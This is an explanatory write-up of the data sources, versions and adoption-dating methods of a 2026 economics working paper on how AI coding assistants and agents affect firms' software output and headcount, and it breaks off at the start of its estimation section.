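# Data and methods of the Chen–Stratton Harvard study of AI coding agents

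## What the study asks, and how software gets from code to customer

Fiona Chen and James Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), subtitled *Bottlenecks in Software Production*, is an economics paper about how a company's software production changes after it starts using AI tools that write code. Chen and Stratton are doctoral candidates in economics at Harvard University. Their data come from Jellyfish, which sells companies an analytics platform for tracking their engineering teams' work. The data cover roughly 700,000 workers at several hundred firms from January 2021 onward. To estimate the tools' effect, they compare firms that adopted them early with firms that adopted them late or not at all.

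The question is whether faster coding makes a firm produce more software. Earlier research had already shown that AI can speed up particular tasks, but public claims about the technology go much further. The paper opens with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has promised "a country of geniuses" in a data center and also warned of mass white-collar job losses. Whether faster tasks transform the economy depends on firms, which have to do a lot of other work before faster programming benefits their customers.

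A tool can speed up coding much more than it increases the amount of finished software. Suppose an engineer needs ten working days to take a feature from request to release, four of them for writing the code. Over 200 days she finishes 20 features. If a tool doubles her coding speed, each feature takes eight days and she finishes 25. Her output rises by only 25 percent, even though no other step got slower. If the new code also needs more checking, the increase is smaller still. Economists call the slow step that limits a process a bottleneck, and they call the share of the coding gain that shows up in finished software the pass-through. Chen and Stratton add that some of the gain may also be lost because the extra code contains errors or because the firm never uses it.

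Chen and Stratton ask the same question about jobs. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they found no statistically significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI, meaning that chance variation could explain any change they estimated. For firms that adopted AI coding agents, the estimates ruled out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in total headcount, which is quite a tight bound. The bound for engineers was much looser, at 13.8 percent, so a typical firm could have lost one engineer in eight and still been within it.

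### One feature, from request to release

For example, customers of an accounting software company might keep asking for a button that downloads an invoice as a PDF. The work begins as an issue, a unit of work in a tracking system such as Jira. The issue has a short description, a person responsible, and a status that changes to "resolved" when the work is finished. Larger changes usually take several issues, and teams group the issues that make up a project or feature into an epic. Here the epic might be "let customers handle their own billing", with the PDF button as one of its nine issues.

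The study's data cover this stage fairly well. The tracking system records who has each issue and how far along it is, and calendar data show the meetings. The data mostly don't show why the company wanted the button or what it turned down to make room for it.

Next the engineer makes her own copy of the code and starts changing it. At each sensible stopping point she saves a commit, an incremental change to the code with a note about what it does. She might make three: one for the function that lays out the invoice, one for the button, and one for the tests (small programs that check whether the new code works). Services such as GitHub store every commit, so Chen and Stratton can count commits and the lines of code added. These counts don't measure effort, so an afternoon of hard thinking that produces four new lines is recorded only as four lines added.

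Once the three commits work, she opens a pull request, which is a request to review all the changes and add them to the main code, the shared version from which the company builds its product. In code review, a colleague reads the changes, comments on them, and either approves them or asks for revisions. Suppose he notices that the button fails on invoices in a foreign currency. She fixes that in a fourth commit, and he approves the changes after looking again. This process leaves detailed records, so the study can observe how long the pull request took to get through review, how many comments it drew, and whether the reviewer asked for revisions.

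After approval, her changes can be merged into the main code. Customers get the button only at deployment, when the company installs the new version on the servers that customers use. This might happen ten minutes later or in a release at the end of the month. Somebody then marks the issue as resolved. The epic is done when the other eight issues are done too.

The study measures deployment only indirectly. Chen and Stratton count a resolved issue as finished software because, in their description, resolution comes "once a body of coding work is deployed to production". But the August version lists personnel data, code, issues, calendars and AI usage as its sources, and none of those is a log of deployments. The measure therefore depends on teams closing issues when the code is deployed, and some teams surely do this more reliably than others.

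The records end there. They don't show whether anybody clicks the button, whether it brings in any money, or whether it takes down the billing system. The software writer Chris Woodruff points out in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) that the paper has no data on incidents, and that a count of bug reports in Jira is very different from a count of outages.

The finished button counts as four commits, one pull request, one resolved issue and a ninth of an epic. These are different units, so one count can rise without the others. If the engineer saves her work twice as often, her commits double but the customer gets the same button.

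### Assistants and agents

Chen and Stratton separate two kinds of AI tool, and they estimate the effects of each separately.

An AI coding assistant, such as GitHub Copilot, suggests code in the editor or a chat window while a person writes. Our engineer types the first line of her invoice function, Copilot proposes the next several, and she accepts, edits or ignores them. She still decides what to build next, saves the commits and opens the pull request.

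An AI coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex, carries out longer coding tasks semi-autonomously. Codex first came out in April 2025. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of Codex usage data by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, distinguishes agents from other tools by delegation. The user hands over a task with many steps, and the agent inspects files, runs commands and creates or changes things by itself. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents, describes a routine in which the agent takes an issue, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request under its own name. The engineer could give Codex the PDF issue before lunch and come back to a pull request.

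So an assistant speeds up the typing between one commit and the next, while an agent can cover the whole stretch from issue to pull request. After that the two cases look much alike, since somebody has to read the code before it goes in. (AI tools for code review exist as well, and most of the firms in the data have them, but people still do most of the reviewing.)

Chen and Stratton had reason to expect the distinction to matter. In an earlier post for Jellyfish, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, they looked only at two interactive tools, Copilot and Cursor (a code editor with AI built in). They sorted about 17 million Jira issues by the kind of work involved and found that adoption raised the share of tasks exposed to AI, mostly coding tasks, by one percentage point from a base of 54 percent. Engineers were getting slightly more coding to do, although many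 people had predicted less. They ended the post by warning that agents "may have vastly different impacts".

### The versions of the paper

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* is a working paper, a draft that economists circulate and revise, often for years, before a journal publishes it. It is also Chen's job market paper, the research that a finishing doctoral candidate shows prospective employers. The numbers have changed considerably between versions, so a figure from the study is hard to interpret without the date of its version.

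| Version | Firms | Workers | Work events | Data end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2026 (first version) | about 500 | about 100,000 | – | – |
| 4 August 2026 | 718 | about 700,000 | about 300 million | March 2026 |
| 14 November 2026 | 655 | 720,542 | 445 million | August 2026 |

A work event is a single recorded action or item, such as coding activity on GitHub, a Jira issue or a calendar entry. The figures in the January row come from Jellyfish, whose announcement describes "a preliminary version" of the paper, presumably the January draft or something close to it, and gives no event count or end date. For November, Woodruff gives the full set of numbers, and the German podcast episode *Produktivität mit KI* (2026), from Software Architektur im Stream, gives the same counts of firms and developers.

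The November version has 63 fewer firms than the August one but nearly 50% more events. Adding five months to a window of more than five years can hardly account for that increase, so the selection of firms or the way of counting must have changed too. The extra months still matter, because the August data stop in the middle of a period when agents were spreading quickly, while the November data run through the summer. Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, although the fastest growth was outside software development.

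The explanation also changed. According to Jellyfish, the preliminary version found faster coding, no significant increase in features shipped and no visible shift toward higher-value work. Jellyfish offered a long list of guesses about why, including code review, requirements gathering, testing and corporate caution. By August, Chen and Stratton had put code review at the center of their explanation, naming it in the abstract as the bottleneck for agents.

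Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the findings. Its announcement advises engineering leaders to map their delivery pipeline and find where work gets stuck, which is more or less what its product is for. According to the August version, Jellyfish reviewed the manuscript only to check that it revealed no proprietary information, and had no say over the scientific content. The funding came from a Stripe fellowship on the economics of AI, a Harvard Kennedy School program on inequality, and Schmidt Sciences.

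In the August version, adopting AI coding agents raised lines of code by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, with no statistically significant increase in resolved issues or epics. In the November version, as Woodruff reports it, lines of code rose by 44 percent, pull requests by 35.7 percent and resolved issues by 13.7 percent, though the increase in resolved issues was of borderline significance.

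Most people who have heard of the study will have heard the August numbers, because the news reports came out in October. Craig Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) appeared on the technology site TechRadar on 12 October, under a headline about a "human bottleneck" slowing everything down. A day later came WinFuture's *Programmier-KI produziert zwar mehr Code, aber nicht mehr Software* (2026), a German report whose title means "Coding AI does produce more code, but not more software". That is stronger than the August finding, which was an increase too small to tell apart from chance rather than no increase. WinFuture also reported that developers end up saving no time, a stronger claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that the gains in coding "do not fully pass through" to output.

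The same article confuses the two kinds of tool in the box of key points at the top, which attributes the 30 percent rise in lines of code to coding assistants. The main text correctly attributes it to agents. The August estimate for coding assistants was 12 percent and not statistically significant.

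## Assembling the data from Jellyfish's records

These estimates rely on records made for managers who want to know how their engineers spend their time. Engineers are expensive, and a company with a few hundred of them can't easily tell how much of last quarter's work went into new features and how much into fixing old ones. It could ask everyone to fill in timecards, but people hate those and fill them in badly. Jellyfish sells software that instead uses engineers' activity in Jira and Git (the version control program that GitHub runs on) to produce what the company calls "virtual time cards". The software counts each full-time engineer as one unit of labor and divides that unit among the tasks she worked on. If the engineer with the PDF button worked on it from Monday to Wednesday and then spent two days on a bug, about three-fifths of her week would go to the button.

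Finance departments also use the results, because accounting rules let a company treat part of the cost of building software as an investment and spread it over several years if it can document the work. Sacra, a research firm that covers private technology companies, describes Jellyfish's customers as medium-sized to large companies on annual subscriptions, usually priced by the number of developers. Jellyfish has recently shifted its sales pitch to AI. On its current product page, *Engineering Intelligence for Your AI-Native SDLC*, it offers to show customers what their AI tools cost and what they get in return, and to compare them with more than 1,000 other engineering organizations. Customers must connect their systems to Jellyfish to use any of these services, which brings the records of several hundred firms together in one place.

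Jellyfish's records have a big advantage over a survey, since nobody has to remember how many pull requests they opened in 2022. But managers look at the same numbers, and an engineer who knows that her manager watches the pull request count has a reason to split one change into two.

### What one record holds

In the August version, Chen and Stratton list five sources, the first of which is HR information. An HR record links a person to an employer and usually to a job title and a team. Chen and Stratton can use these records to identify and count the workers, which they need to do to calculate output per worker from a firm's total output.

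The data on coding activity come from version control systems such as GitHub. Each commit record contains the lines of code, the author and the time, so the study can assign the code to a worker and a month. Pull request records also contain the dates of each review. Neither type of record measures code quality, except indirectly when a reviewer sends code back.

The third source is issue tracking. According to Jellyfish's *Platform Integrations*, the connection to Jira brings in epics, issues and statuses. Issues also have written descriptions, which are useful because counting issues gives a one-line fix the same weight as a month of work. In their earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini read 1 percent of the issues, drawn from every company, and sort them into twelve categories such as bug, testing and security. They then trained a smaller model on those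 labels to label the other 99 percent. The issue records can therefore show what kind of work people were doing and how much they finished.

Calendar records, such as those from Google Calendar, have a start time, an end time and a list of people. They can show whether engineers spend more or less of the week in meetings after their firm adopts AI.

The last source is AI usage, which the August version takes from three tools: GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent). A record might show that an engineer has a license, or that she used the tool in a given week. Jellyfish reports the two separately in its August 2026 benchmark, a public set of statistics about its data. The study uses AI usage records to date each firm's adoption. A firm whose engineers use only Codex would have no such records.

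The five sources are useful together only if each person's GitHub account, Jira account and HR record can be matched. If the matching fails, one engineer appears in the data as two workers, each seemingly half as productive. Jellyfish advertises that its software cleans and normalizes the signals from the different tools.

### How big the dataset is

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
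| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Workers | 725,938 | 720,542 |
| Jira issues | 68.3 million | – |
| Commits | about 201 million | – |
| Pull requests | 49.1 million | – |
| Calendar events | 21.3 million | – |
| All work events, as stated | about 300 million | 445 million |

The exact worker count and the counts by type in the August column are reported figures. The counts by type add up to about 340 million events, while the total in the August abstract is 300 million. Double counting may explain the difference, since a pull request is mostly a bundle of commits. Leaving out pull requests gives 291 million, which rounds to 300 million, but this explanation is only a guess. For November, Woodruff gives the totals without a breakdown.

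If the August total was really 340 million events, the November total is 31 percent higher, which is still a large increase for five extra months. Those months would have to average about 21 million events each, compared with about 5.4 million a month in the August data. Recent months are surely busier than those in 2021, with more firms connected and agents writing code around the clock, but probably not four times busier than the average.

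The calendar data contain surprisingly few events, only 29 per worker over more than five years. Plenty of engineers have that many meetings in a month. Even if each event had five attendees and was counted only once, each worker would average about two meetings a month. Presumably many firms never connected their calendars, so any result about meetings is based on a much smaller group than the full sample.

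The number of workers is surprisingly high. Jellyfish's benchmark for March 2026, the month in which the August version's data end, covered 200,000 engineers at more than 700 companies. The August version has about the same number of firms but more than three times as many people. Part of the difference must come from the longer period, because a count that starts in January 2021 includes everyone who has left since. HR systems also list people who aren't engineers, such as designers and product managers. The 100,000 software engineers that Jellyfish reported for the preliminary version look more like a count of people who write code. Woodruff calls all 720,542 people in the November version engineers, but the August version's term for its 700,000, "workers", is safer.

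### From events to a monthly panel

Chen and Stratton have to turn the list of 300 million events into a panel, a table that follows the same people or firms over time, before they can estimate anything. Suppose an engineer at Firm A saves commits on 3 and 20 March, and on 24 March closes an issue that she began in February. Her March row in the panel shows two commits and one resolved issue, but not the exact days or when she began the issue.

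In the earlier post, Chen and Stratton used rows like this, one for each worker in each month. Their measure of productivity was the share of a worker's tasks in a month that she completed within ten days. Adding up the workers gives a row for each firm in each month, which is the natural form for questions about adoption or headcount. Here is an invented example with two firms:

| Firm | Month | Active workers | Commits | Pull requests | Resolved issues | Agent in use |
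|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 40 | 800 | 200 | 120 | no |
| A | February | 40 | 820 | 210 | 118 | no |
| A | March | 41 | 1,000 | 250 | 124 | yes |
| B | January | – | – | – | – | – |
| B | February | 150 | 2,700 | 640 | 410 | no |
| B | March | 148 | 2,680 | 650 | 405 | no |

Firm A starts using an agent in March. Its pull requests rise by 19 percent from February, and its resolved issues by 5 percent. Firm B changes very little, so it is a useful comparison.

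The dashes for Firm B in January mean that its records start in February, not that it resolved no issues. Filling them in with zeros would make Firm B appear to go from no output to 410 resolved issues in a month. Leaving the row blank solves that problem but creates a smaller one. The average number of resolved issues per firm still jumps from 120 in January to 264 in February because a bigger firm joined the table, even though neither firm got faster. An analyst can avoid misreading this jump by comparing each firm with its own past.

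### Adding headcount from LinkedIn

Jellyfish's records mostly cover the engineering department, so they are a poor guide to whether a company's total employment is shrinking. A firm that lets go of half its customer support staff might look the same in GitHub. Chen and Stratton therefore use Jellyfish only to count engineers, whom they measure as active workers on the platform, and measure total employment by counting the people who list the firm as their employer on LinkedIn.

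The LinkedIn job histories reportedly come from Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data. Empirical Economics of AI's catalogue entry *Revelio Labs Workforce Intelligence Data* describes the data as drawn from public online profiles, job postings and other sources. Each job on a profile has a start date and usually an end date, so a profile that reads "Accountant, Firm A, March 2022 to present" adds one to Firm A's headcount in every month from March 2022 onward. Adding up the profiles gives each firm a monthly headcount, which can be added to the panel as a column. Matching the headcounts to the panel requires firm names, so it has to happen before anyone removes them.

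People are slow to update their profiles, especially after losing a job. If an accountant is laid off in May and changes her profile in September, the headcount is too high for four months. Job losses would show up late, and the most recent ones might not show up in the data at all. This is a concern for agents because they spread so recently. Some people have no profile, but that matters less as long as their share of the staff stays about the same.

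The count of active workers has a different weakness. If "active" means that a person has left some trace in the coding systems, a product manager who starts making small changes with Claude Code would become an active worker, and engineering employment would seem to rise even though the firm hired nobody. If a firm's number of active workers rises while its number of engineers on LinkedIn stays flat, the definition of "active" probably explains the increase.

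### Customers who opted in

The firms in the data pay for engineering analytics, so they aren't a random sample of companies that write software. In the earlier post, Chen and Stratton said their data came from client firms that had opted into research. Sacra's description suggests that few of them are small. Woodruff adds that such firms are presumably more disciplined than average.

This selection doesn't by itself bias the comparison between firms in the data, because early and late adopters are all Jellyfish customers. It becomes a problem when someone applies the result to a firm outside the data. A disciplined firm probably insists on proper code review, so extra code has to wait for reviewers. A less disciplined firm might approve the code with little scrutiny, and would then have a smaller bottleneck and more bugs. Because the study's central finding is about review, the selection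 could matter quite a lot.

The LinkedIn data include companies that don't use Jellyfish, so they allow a partial check on whether the firms in the study resemble other software employers. Comparing headcounts would show whether the study's firms were already larger or growing faster before AI tools arrived, but not whether they review code more carefully.

### Firms that come and go

Firms join the platform at different times, and some leave. Sacra reports that when a new customer signs up, Jellyfish can load 12 to 18 months of its history. A firm that joined in January 2024 might have records from the second half of 2022 but probably none from 2021. The panel starts in January 2021, so the records of many firms in it must start later.

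The timing of a firm's entry could be related to AI. Jellyfish now sells its product as a way to find out whether AI tools are worth the money, so some firms probably sign up just as they roll the tools out. For those firms, nearly all the data from before adoption comes from the loaded history, and a year or so is a short baseline. One could test whether this matters by repeating the analysis using only firms with records for the whole period. If the estimates changed a lot, firms entering and leaving the data would be a likely cause.

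The reason the number of firms fell from 718 to 655 is unknown. Jellyfish had plenty of companies to study, as its public benchmark grew from more than 700 companies in March 2026 to more than 1,300 in August. The total number of workers fell by only about 5,400. If nothing else had changed, the 63 missing firms would have averaged about 86 workers each, compared with about 1,000 for firms in the August version. That would fit a new rule that drops small firms or firms with patchy records. But the five extra months also brought in new workers, and the 655 firms may include some that weren't in the August version, so the firms that dropped out may have been larger than this. Running the November analysis on the firms that appear in both versions would make the rise in the estimates easier to interpret.

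### Accounts that aren't people

Companies used bots long before AI agents. A common kind opens a pull request whenever outside code that the company relies on has a new version. In a simple count, these pull requests look much like an engineer's, so a firm can seem very productive in a month when it turns on such a bot.

Agents make the problem harder because their output is part of what the study is meant to measure. Suppose ten engineers open 100 pull requests in a month and an agent opens another 50 under its own account. Crediting all 150 to the engineers gives 15 per worker. Counting the agent as an eleventh worker gives 13.6. Excluding all non-human accounts gives 10 and leaves out the agent's work. The first figure is the right one for a study of what the firm produces, but getting it requires telling the agent apart from both the engineers and conventional bots.

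Jellyfish classes a pull request as agent-generated if an agent opened it or if it contains commits from an agent's account. This definition would miss an agent that works under the engineer's own name. In the August 2026 benchmark, agents accounted for 48 percent of pull requests at the companies that use them most. The March figure was 14 percent, under a slightly differently worded definition. The way a study treats agents' accounts could therefore have affected the March data modestly and the August data much more.

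Inactive accounts, by contrast, inflate the count of workers. If 20 people leave a firm of 100 and their accounts stay open, the count stays at 100, and output per worker looks a fifth lower than it is. Counting only active workers mostly avoids this. A sudden drop in the number of accounts with no drop in commits would suggest that the firm had only removed old accounts.

### Access, funding and Jellyfish's role

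Other researchers can't obtain the Jellyfish data, which Chen and Stratton describe as proprietary. They can get Revelio's data through Wharton's research data service or a license for a particular project, but without the firms' names they couldn't rebuild even the headcount figures. A mistake in building the panel, such as filling in a blank with a zero, could therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Publishing the programs that build the panel would at least let readers look for such errors. Jellyfish's public benchmarks allow a rough check on totals but not on effects, and Jellyfish warns in the August benchmark that its comparisons are "correlational rather than causal".

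Chen and Stratton base their results on aggregated, anonymized data, so readers can't look up what happened at a particular company. The research agreement required Jellyfish to check the manuscript for proprietary information. The acknowledgments thank four members of Jellyfish's team, none of them an author, for their partnership and expertise. The four include Nicholas Arcolano, the head of research, and Andrew Lau and David Gourley, whom the industry site Platform Engineering lists among the company's founders.

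The study's funding came from outside Jellyfish. Chen is an affiliate of one of the funders, the Stone Program at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to Social Finance Institute's *Fiona Chen*. Such an affiliation is ordinary for a doctoral student, and the program studies inequality and doesn't sell coding tools.

Jellyfish is free to publicize the research as it likes. In a March press release, Jellyfish (2026) listed the study among signs of the company's momentum. The release said that AI was making coding faster and that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. It left out the finding that firms weren't shipping significantly more features, which Jellyfish had called the more interesting one when it announced the study.

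## Dating each firm's adoption of assistants and agents

Firm A in the invented panel switches from "no" to "yes" in March, when it starts using an agent. The months before the switch represent the firm without the agent, and the later months represent the firm with it. If Firm A's engineers had actually started in January, two months of agent-written code would be counted in the period before adoption, and the jump in March would look smaller than it truly was.

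Every adopting firm in the data needs an adoption date, and many need two because Chen and Stratton estimate the effects of assistants and agents separately. A wrong date can distort the estimate even if the commit and pull request counts are correct.

### The rule

In a footnote to their earlier post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton date a firm's adoption of AI to when it "begins using a business license" for GitHub Copilot or Cursor, according to Jellyfish's connections to the two tools. From then on, they count everyone at the firm as working with AI, regardless of how much each person uses the tools or whether they use them at all.

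The phrase "begins using" is ambiguous. If a company buys 200 licenses in March and hands them out in May, the phrase could mean either month.

The August version of the paper adds Claude Code to the usage records and separates assistants from agents. Its introduction describes the treatment as firm-level adoption but doesn't give the threshold for adoption, which could be one license, one active user or some minimum share of the engineers. It also doesn't list which products count as agents. Woodruff's account of the November version mentions records of "which firms adopted which AI coding tools and when" but doesn't give the threshold either.

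The list of products matters a lot because people in the field disagree about which tools count as agents. In the earlier post, Chen and Stratton called Copilot and Cursor interactive, and gave Codex and Devin (an agent from the company Cognition) as examples of agentic tools. Nicholas Arcolano, Jellyfish's head of research, used a similar grouping in a 2025 conference talk. According to a summary by the organizer, AI Engineer, he put Claude Code with Copilot and Cursor, and named Devin and Codex as the autonomous agents. By that grouping, none of the three tools in the August version's usage records is an agent. Chen and Stratton must therefore classify the tools differently or date agent adoption from some other record.

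Copilot and Cursor have also added agent features since they came out. Cursor now has an agent mode, and Microsoft's rollout of coding agents in early 2026 included GitHub's Copilot CLI, a version of Copilot that engineers run from the command line. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, class Copilot CLI as agentic, alongside Claude Code. A firm that has paid for Copilot since 2023 may have started using agents in 2025 without buying a new product, so its original license date can't show when it adopted them.

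If an analyst always counts Copilot and Cursor as assistants, a firm whose engineers use the tools' agent features is recorded as having no agents. If she counts them as agents from the license date, the agent period includes a couple of years of autocomplete use. Both choices make agents look less effective than they are. It is better to date agent adoption from the first use of an agent feature, provided the usage records distinguish between features.

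*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) avoids the problem by looking at the code itself. It covers software projects rather than firms, and dates adoption from the first month in which a project has a pull request attributed to an agent. It also separates adopting projects with no trace of an AI code editor from those that had one before the agent arrived. This split is useful because the two groups have different baselines. For a firm that already had Copilot, the effect of an agent is whatever it adds to Copilot.

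### License, first use or share of users

At a hypothetical company with 200 engineers, two try Cursor in January, the company buys licenses for everybody in March, and 40 engineers use it every week by August. A rule based on first recorded use would date adoption to January. A rule based on license purchases would give March, and one requiring 20 percent of engineers to be active would give August.

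The best argument for using the license date is that it marks a company decision, so it doesn't depend on how keen particular engineers are. It also fits what a manager wants to know, which is what happens if she buys the tool. However, a license can go unused for months. Using the date of first use avoids that problem, but one curious engineer can then set the date for a company of 2,000.

Adoption dates based on a minimum share of users come closest to when output should start to change. But engineers take up a tool faster where it works well, so the firms that pass 20 percent early will tend to be those where the tool was most useful. The cutoff is also arbitrary. One participant in Jellyfish's *From Hype to Impact*, a discussion of how companies should track their AI tools, says there is "no magic number". The possible measures in that discussion include licenses held, engineers using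 them, and daily or weekly users.

Adoption at a real company can be much messier than at the imaginary one. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a business software company with several hundred engineers. The company's records of Cursor use start in February 2025. In June, the chief technology officer emailed the engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months, and records of Claude Code use start in July. The company dropped Cursor in February 2026 and introduced agents it had built in-house at about the same time.

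Under the rule in the earlier post, this company adopted AI no later than February 2025. If Claude Code counts as the agent, the company adopted agents in July, one month after the email. The in-house agents would not appear in records of Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. A date that marks only the start of adoption also cannot show that the company later stopped using Cursor.

Even Claude Code changed during the period. Anthropic released three new models, and developers regarded two of them at release as large advances for agents: Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A firm that adopted Claude Code in July 2025 therefore started with a weaker agent than one that adopted it in March 2026, but both count as the same event when adoption is dated.

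Researchers without Jellyfish's records have dated adoption in other ways, which have their own gaps. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, use Denmark's official survey of firms' technology use. A survey can cover any tool, even one that nobody tracks. However, the questions about AI only began in 2022, so they can identify a firm's first year of use only if it was 2023 or later. They then follow employment month by month in payroll data, which are much more precise than their adoption dates.

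*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) uses GitHub's own records of which firms adopted Copilot, so it doesn't depend on a customer connecting the tool to another company's platform. It also relies less on the adoption date, because it compares firms whose GitHub contracts came up for review earlier with firms whose contracts came up later. Those review dates don't change if engineers quietly use AI at home. GitHub's Copilot records still wouldn't show whether a firm was using Cursor.

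### Firm-level adoption and dilution

Chen and Stratton date adoption by firm rather than by engineer. This lowers the estimated effect (economists call this dilution) whenever some engineers don't use the tool, because the average includes them.

Suppose 40 percent of a firm's engineers use agents, and each of them writes 75 percent more code than before. The other 60 percent write the same amount as before. If everybody wrote equally much at the start, the firm's code rises by

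0.40 × 75% = 30%.

The same 30 percent increase could come from a fifth of the engineers writing 150 percent more code, or from all of them writing 30 percent more. The firm-level estimate would be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires data on how many people use the tool.

The calculation gets a little harder when the users aren't typical. If the 40 percent who use agents wrote 60 percent of the code before adopting them, a 75 percent gain per user raises the firm's code by 45 percent instead of 30. Agents can also affect people who don't use them. If the non-users write 5 percent less because they spend more time reviewing other people's code, the original 30 percent gain falls to 27. Dividing that by the share of users would give a gain of 67.5 percent per user, below the true 75.

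Chen and Stratton raise dilution in a footnote to the August version. They note that their estimates for code are at the lower end of recent work and say that this "likely reflects" their use of firm-level adoption. But elsewhere in the introduction, they call the 30 percent rise in lines of code an "individual-level productivity gain". A reader could easily take that to mean that an engineer who starts using an agent writes 30 percent more. If many engineers at the adopting firms don't use agents, those who do must be gaining more than 30 percent.

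Dilution probably isn't the whole explanation. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that individual Microsoft engineers who adopted the command-line agents merged about 24 percent more pull requests. Chen and Stratton's August estimate for whole firms was almost the same, at 23 percent. If only 40 percent of engineers at those firms used agents, each user would have to open about 58 percent more pull requests, more than twice the Microsoft gain. Take-up may have been much higher than 40 percent, or the two groups of engineers may have used the tools differently.

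Take-up also changes after a firm adopts. If agents raised each user's output by a constant 75 percent, the firm's code output would be up by 7.5 percent when a tenth of the engineers used them and by 30 percent when two-fifths did. The estimated effect would grow from month to month even if no individual user got faster. Rising take-up could also explain some of the difference between versions of the paper. The estimate for lines of code went from 30 percent in August to 44 percent in November, and an increase in take-up from 40 to 59 percent would be enough to produce that rise. Better agents would also raise the estimate, and the change in which firms are in the data might too.

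The individual-level estimate is more useful to an engineer who wants to know how much an agent would help her. But individual dates introduce another kind of selection, since engineers choose when to start. At Microsoft, first use spread through colleagues, so an engineer's date depended partly on who she worked with. Firm-level dates avoid comparing enthusiasts with their reluctant colleagues. They also suit a study of finished software, which usually takes a whole team to produce.

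### Errors and their direction

Take a firm that produces 100 units of code a month without AI and 130 with it, so the true effect is 30 percent.

Engineers may use AI privately before their employer pays for it. Johnston and colleagues treat personal and organizational accounts as separate populations of Codex users, and records of business licenses would miss the personal accounts. If private use had already raised the firm's output from 100 to 110, and output then rose to 130 at the license date, the measured rise would be 18 percent instead of 30 percent.

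Tools missing from the usage records can put a firm in the wrong group. Jellyfish offers connections to Windsurf, Gemini Code Assist and Amazon Q, but the August version's usage records don't cover them. A firm that relies on one of these tools, or on Codex, might therefore appear to use no AI and serve as a comparison for the adopters. If one in five comparison firms were in this position and also got the 30 percent gain, the comparison group's code would rise by 6 percent on average, and the estimated effect would shrink from 30 percentage points to 24.

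A pilot can make a firm's adoption date appear too early. Chen and Stratton mention small-scale piloting as one of the usual steps before a company buys a new technology. If ten of a firm's 200 engineers test an agent for six months, and each writes 75 percent more code, the firm's total rises by less than 4 percent. If the firm then offers the agent to everyone and 40 percent use it with the same gain, the total rises to 30 percent above its original level. An analyst who dated adoption from the start of the pilot would find an average effect of about 17 percent over the first year.

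A firm might also connect its AI tools to Jellyfish long after it started using them. For example, it might have used Copilot since March 2023 but connected it in January 2025. Unless the connection also imports the older usage data, the firm would appear to adopt Copilot in January 2025. Nothing about its engineers' work changed then, so its measured gain would be about zero.

All of these errors lower the estimated gain in code, and they would also lower the estimated gain in resolved issues. If bad dates cut a 40 percent gain in code to 20 percent, they would cut a 12 percent gain in finished software to about 6 percent. The pass-through is three-tenths in both cases, but a 6 percent gain is much harder to distinguish from chance variation than a 12 percent one. If the dates are poor, a finding of "no statistically significant increase" in finished software is therefore weaker evidence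 that the gains in code don't fully pass through.

Later adoption of agents could also inflate the estimate for assistants. A firm that adopted Copilot in 2023 and an agent in September 2025 has several months of agent-written code at the end of its records. If the analysis of assistants included those months without accounting for the agent, it would attribute the agent's output to Copilot.

### A rise before the recorded date

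If the recorded adoption dates are too late, the error may be visible when an analyst aligns the adopting firms by those dates and compares their code with other firms' code month by month. The invented figures below show the adopters' percentage lead if the true effect is 30 percent and starts immediately.

| Months from recorded date | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dates correct | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
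| Half the firms dated two months late | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| All firms dated two months late | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All firms dated two years late | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

In the second and third rows, adopters pull ahead before their assigned adoption dates, which is a sign that something is wrong. The dates may be too late, or the firms that bought AI tools may have already been growing faster. Faster prior growth would probably produce a more gradual rise, but misdating can also look gradual, since the dates will be one month late for some firms and six months late for others.

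The last row is more worrying because the check misses it completely. The adopters are 30 percent ahead in every month shown, so nothing changes around the recorded date. An analyst who compares each firm with its own past would treat the higher level as normal and find no effect. A flat line before adoption is therefore good evidence against short delays, but not against very long ones.

Searching pull requests is one way to catch the long delays. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* started from a dataset that began in December 2024, after most of the agents had come out, so a project that already had an agent by then would have seemed to adopt it that month. The researchers therefore searched all the projects' pull requests from January 2024 onward for earlier signs of an agent. A similar search of Jellyfish's pull requests could show which firms were using agents before their recorded dates.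 It would miss agents that worked under an engineer's name, and it would do little for assistants, which don't open pull requests.

### How many firms adopted, and when

Neither the introduction to the August version nor Woodruff's summary of the November version gives the number of firms that adopted assistants or agents, or the months in which they did so. The summary's figure of 79.1 percent is the share of firms that had adopted AI tools for code review, not the share with coding agents.

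Jellyfish's public figures roughly indicate when firms adopted these tools. In March 2026, the last month in the August data, Jellyfish reported that more than half of the companies in its benchmark used AI coding tools consistently, and that 64 percent generated most of their code with AI assistance. Pull requests made entirely by agents were still a small share of the total but were growing exponentially. Many firms that had adopted agents by then had probably done so recently, so the August version would have only a few months of data on their work after adoption.

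## Estimating the effect by comparing early, late and non-adopting firms

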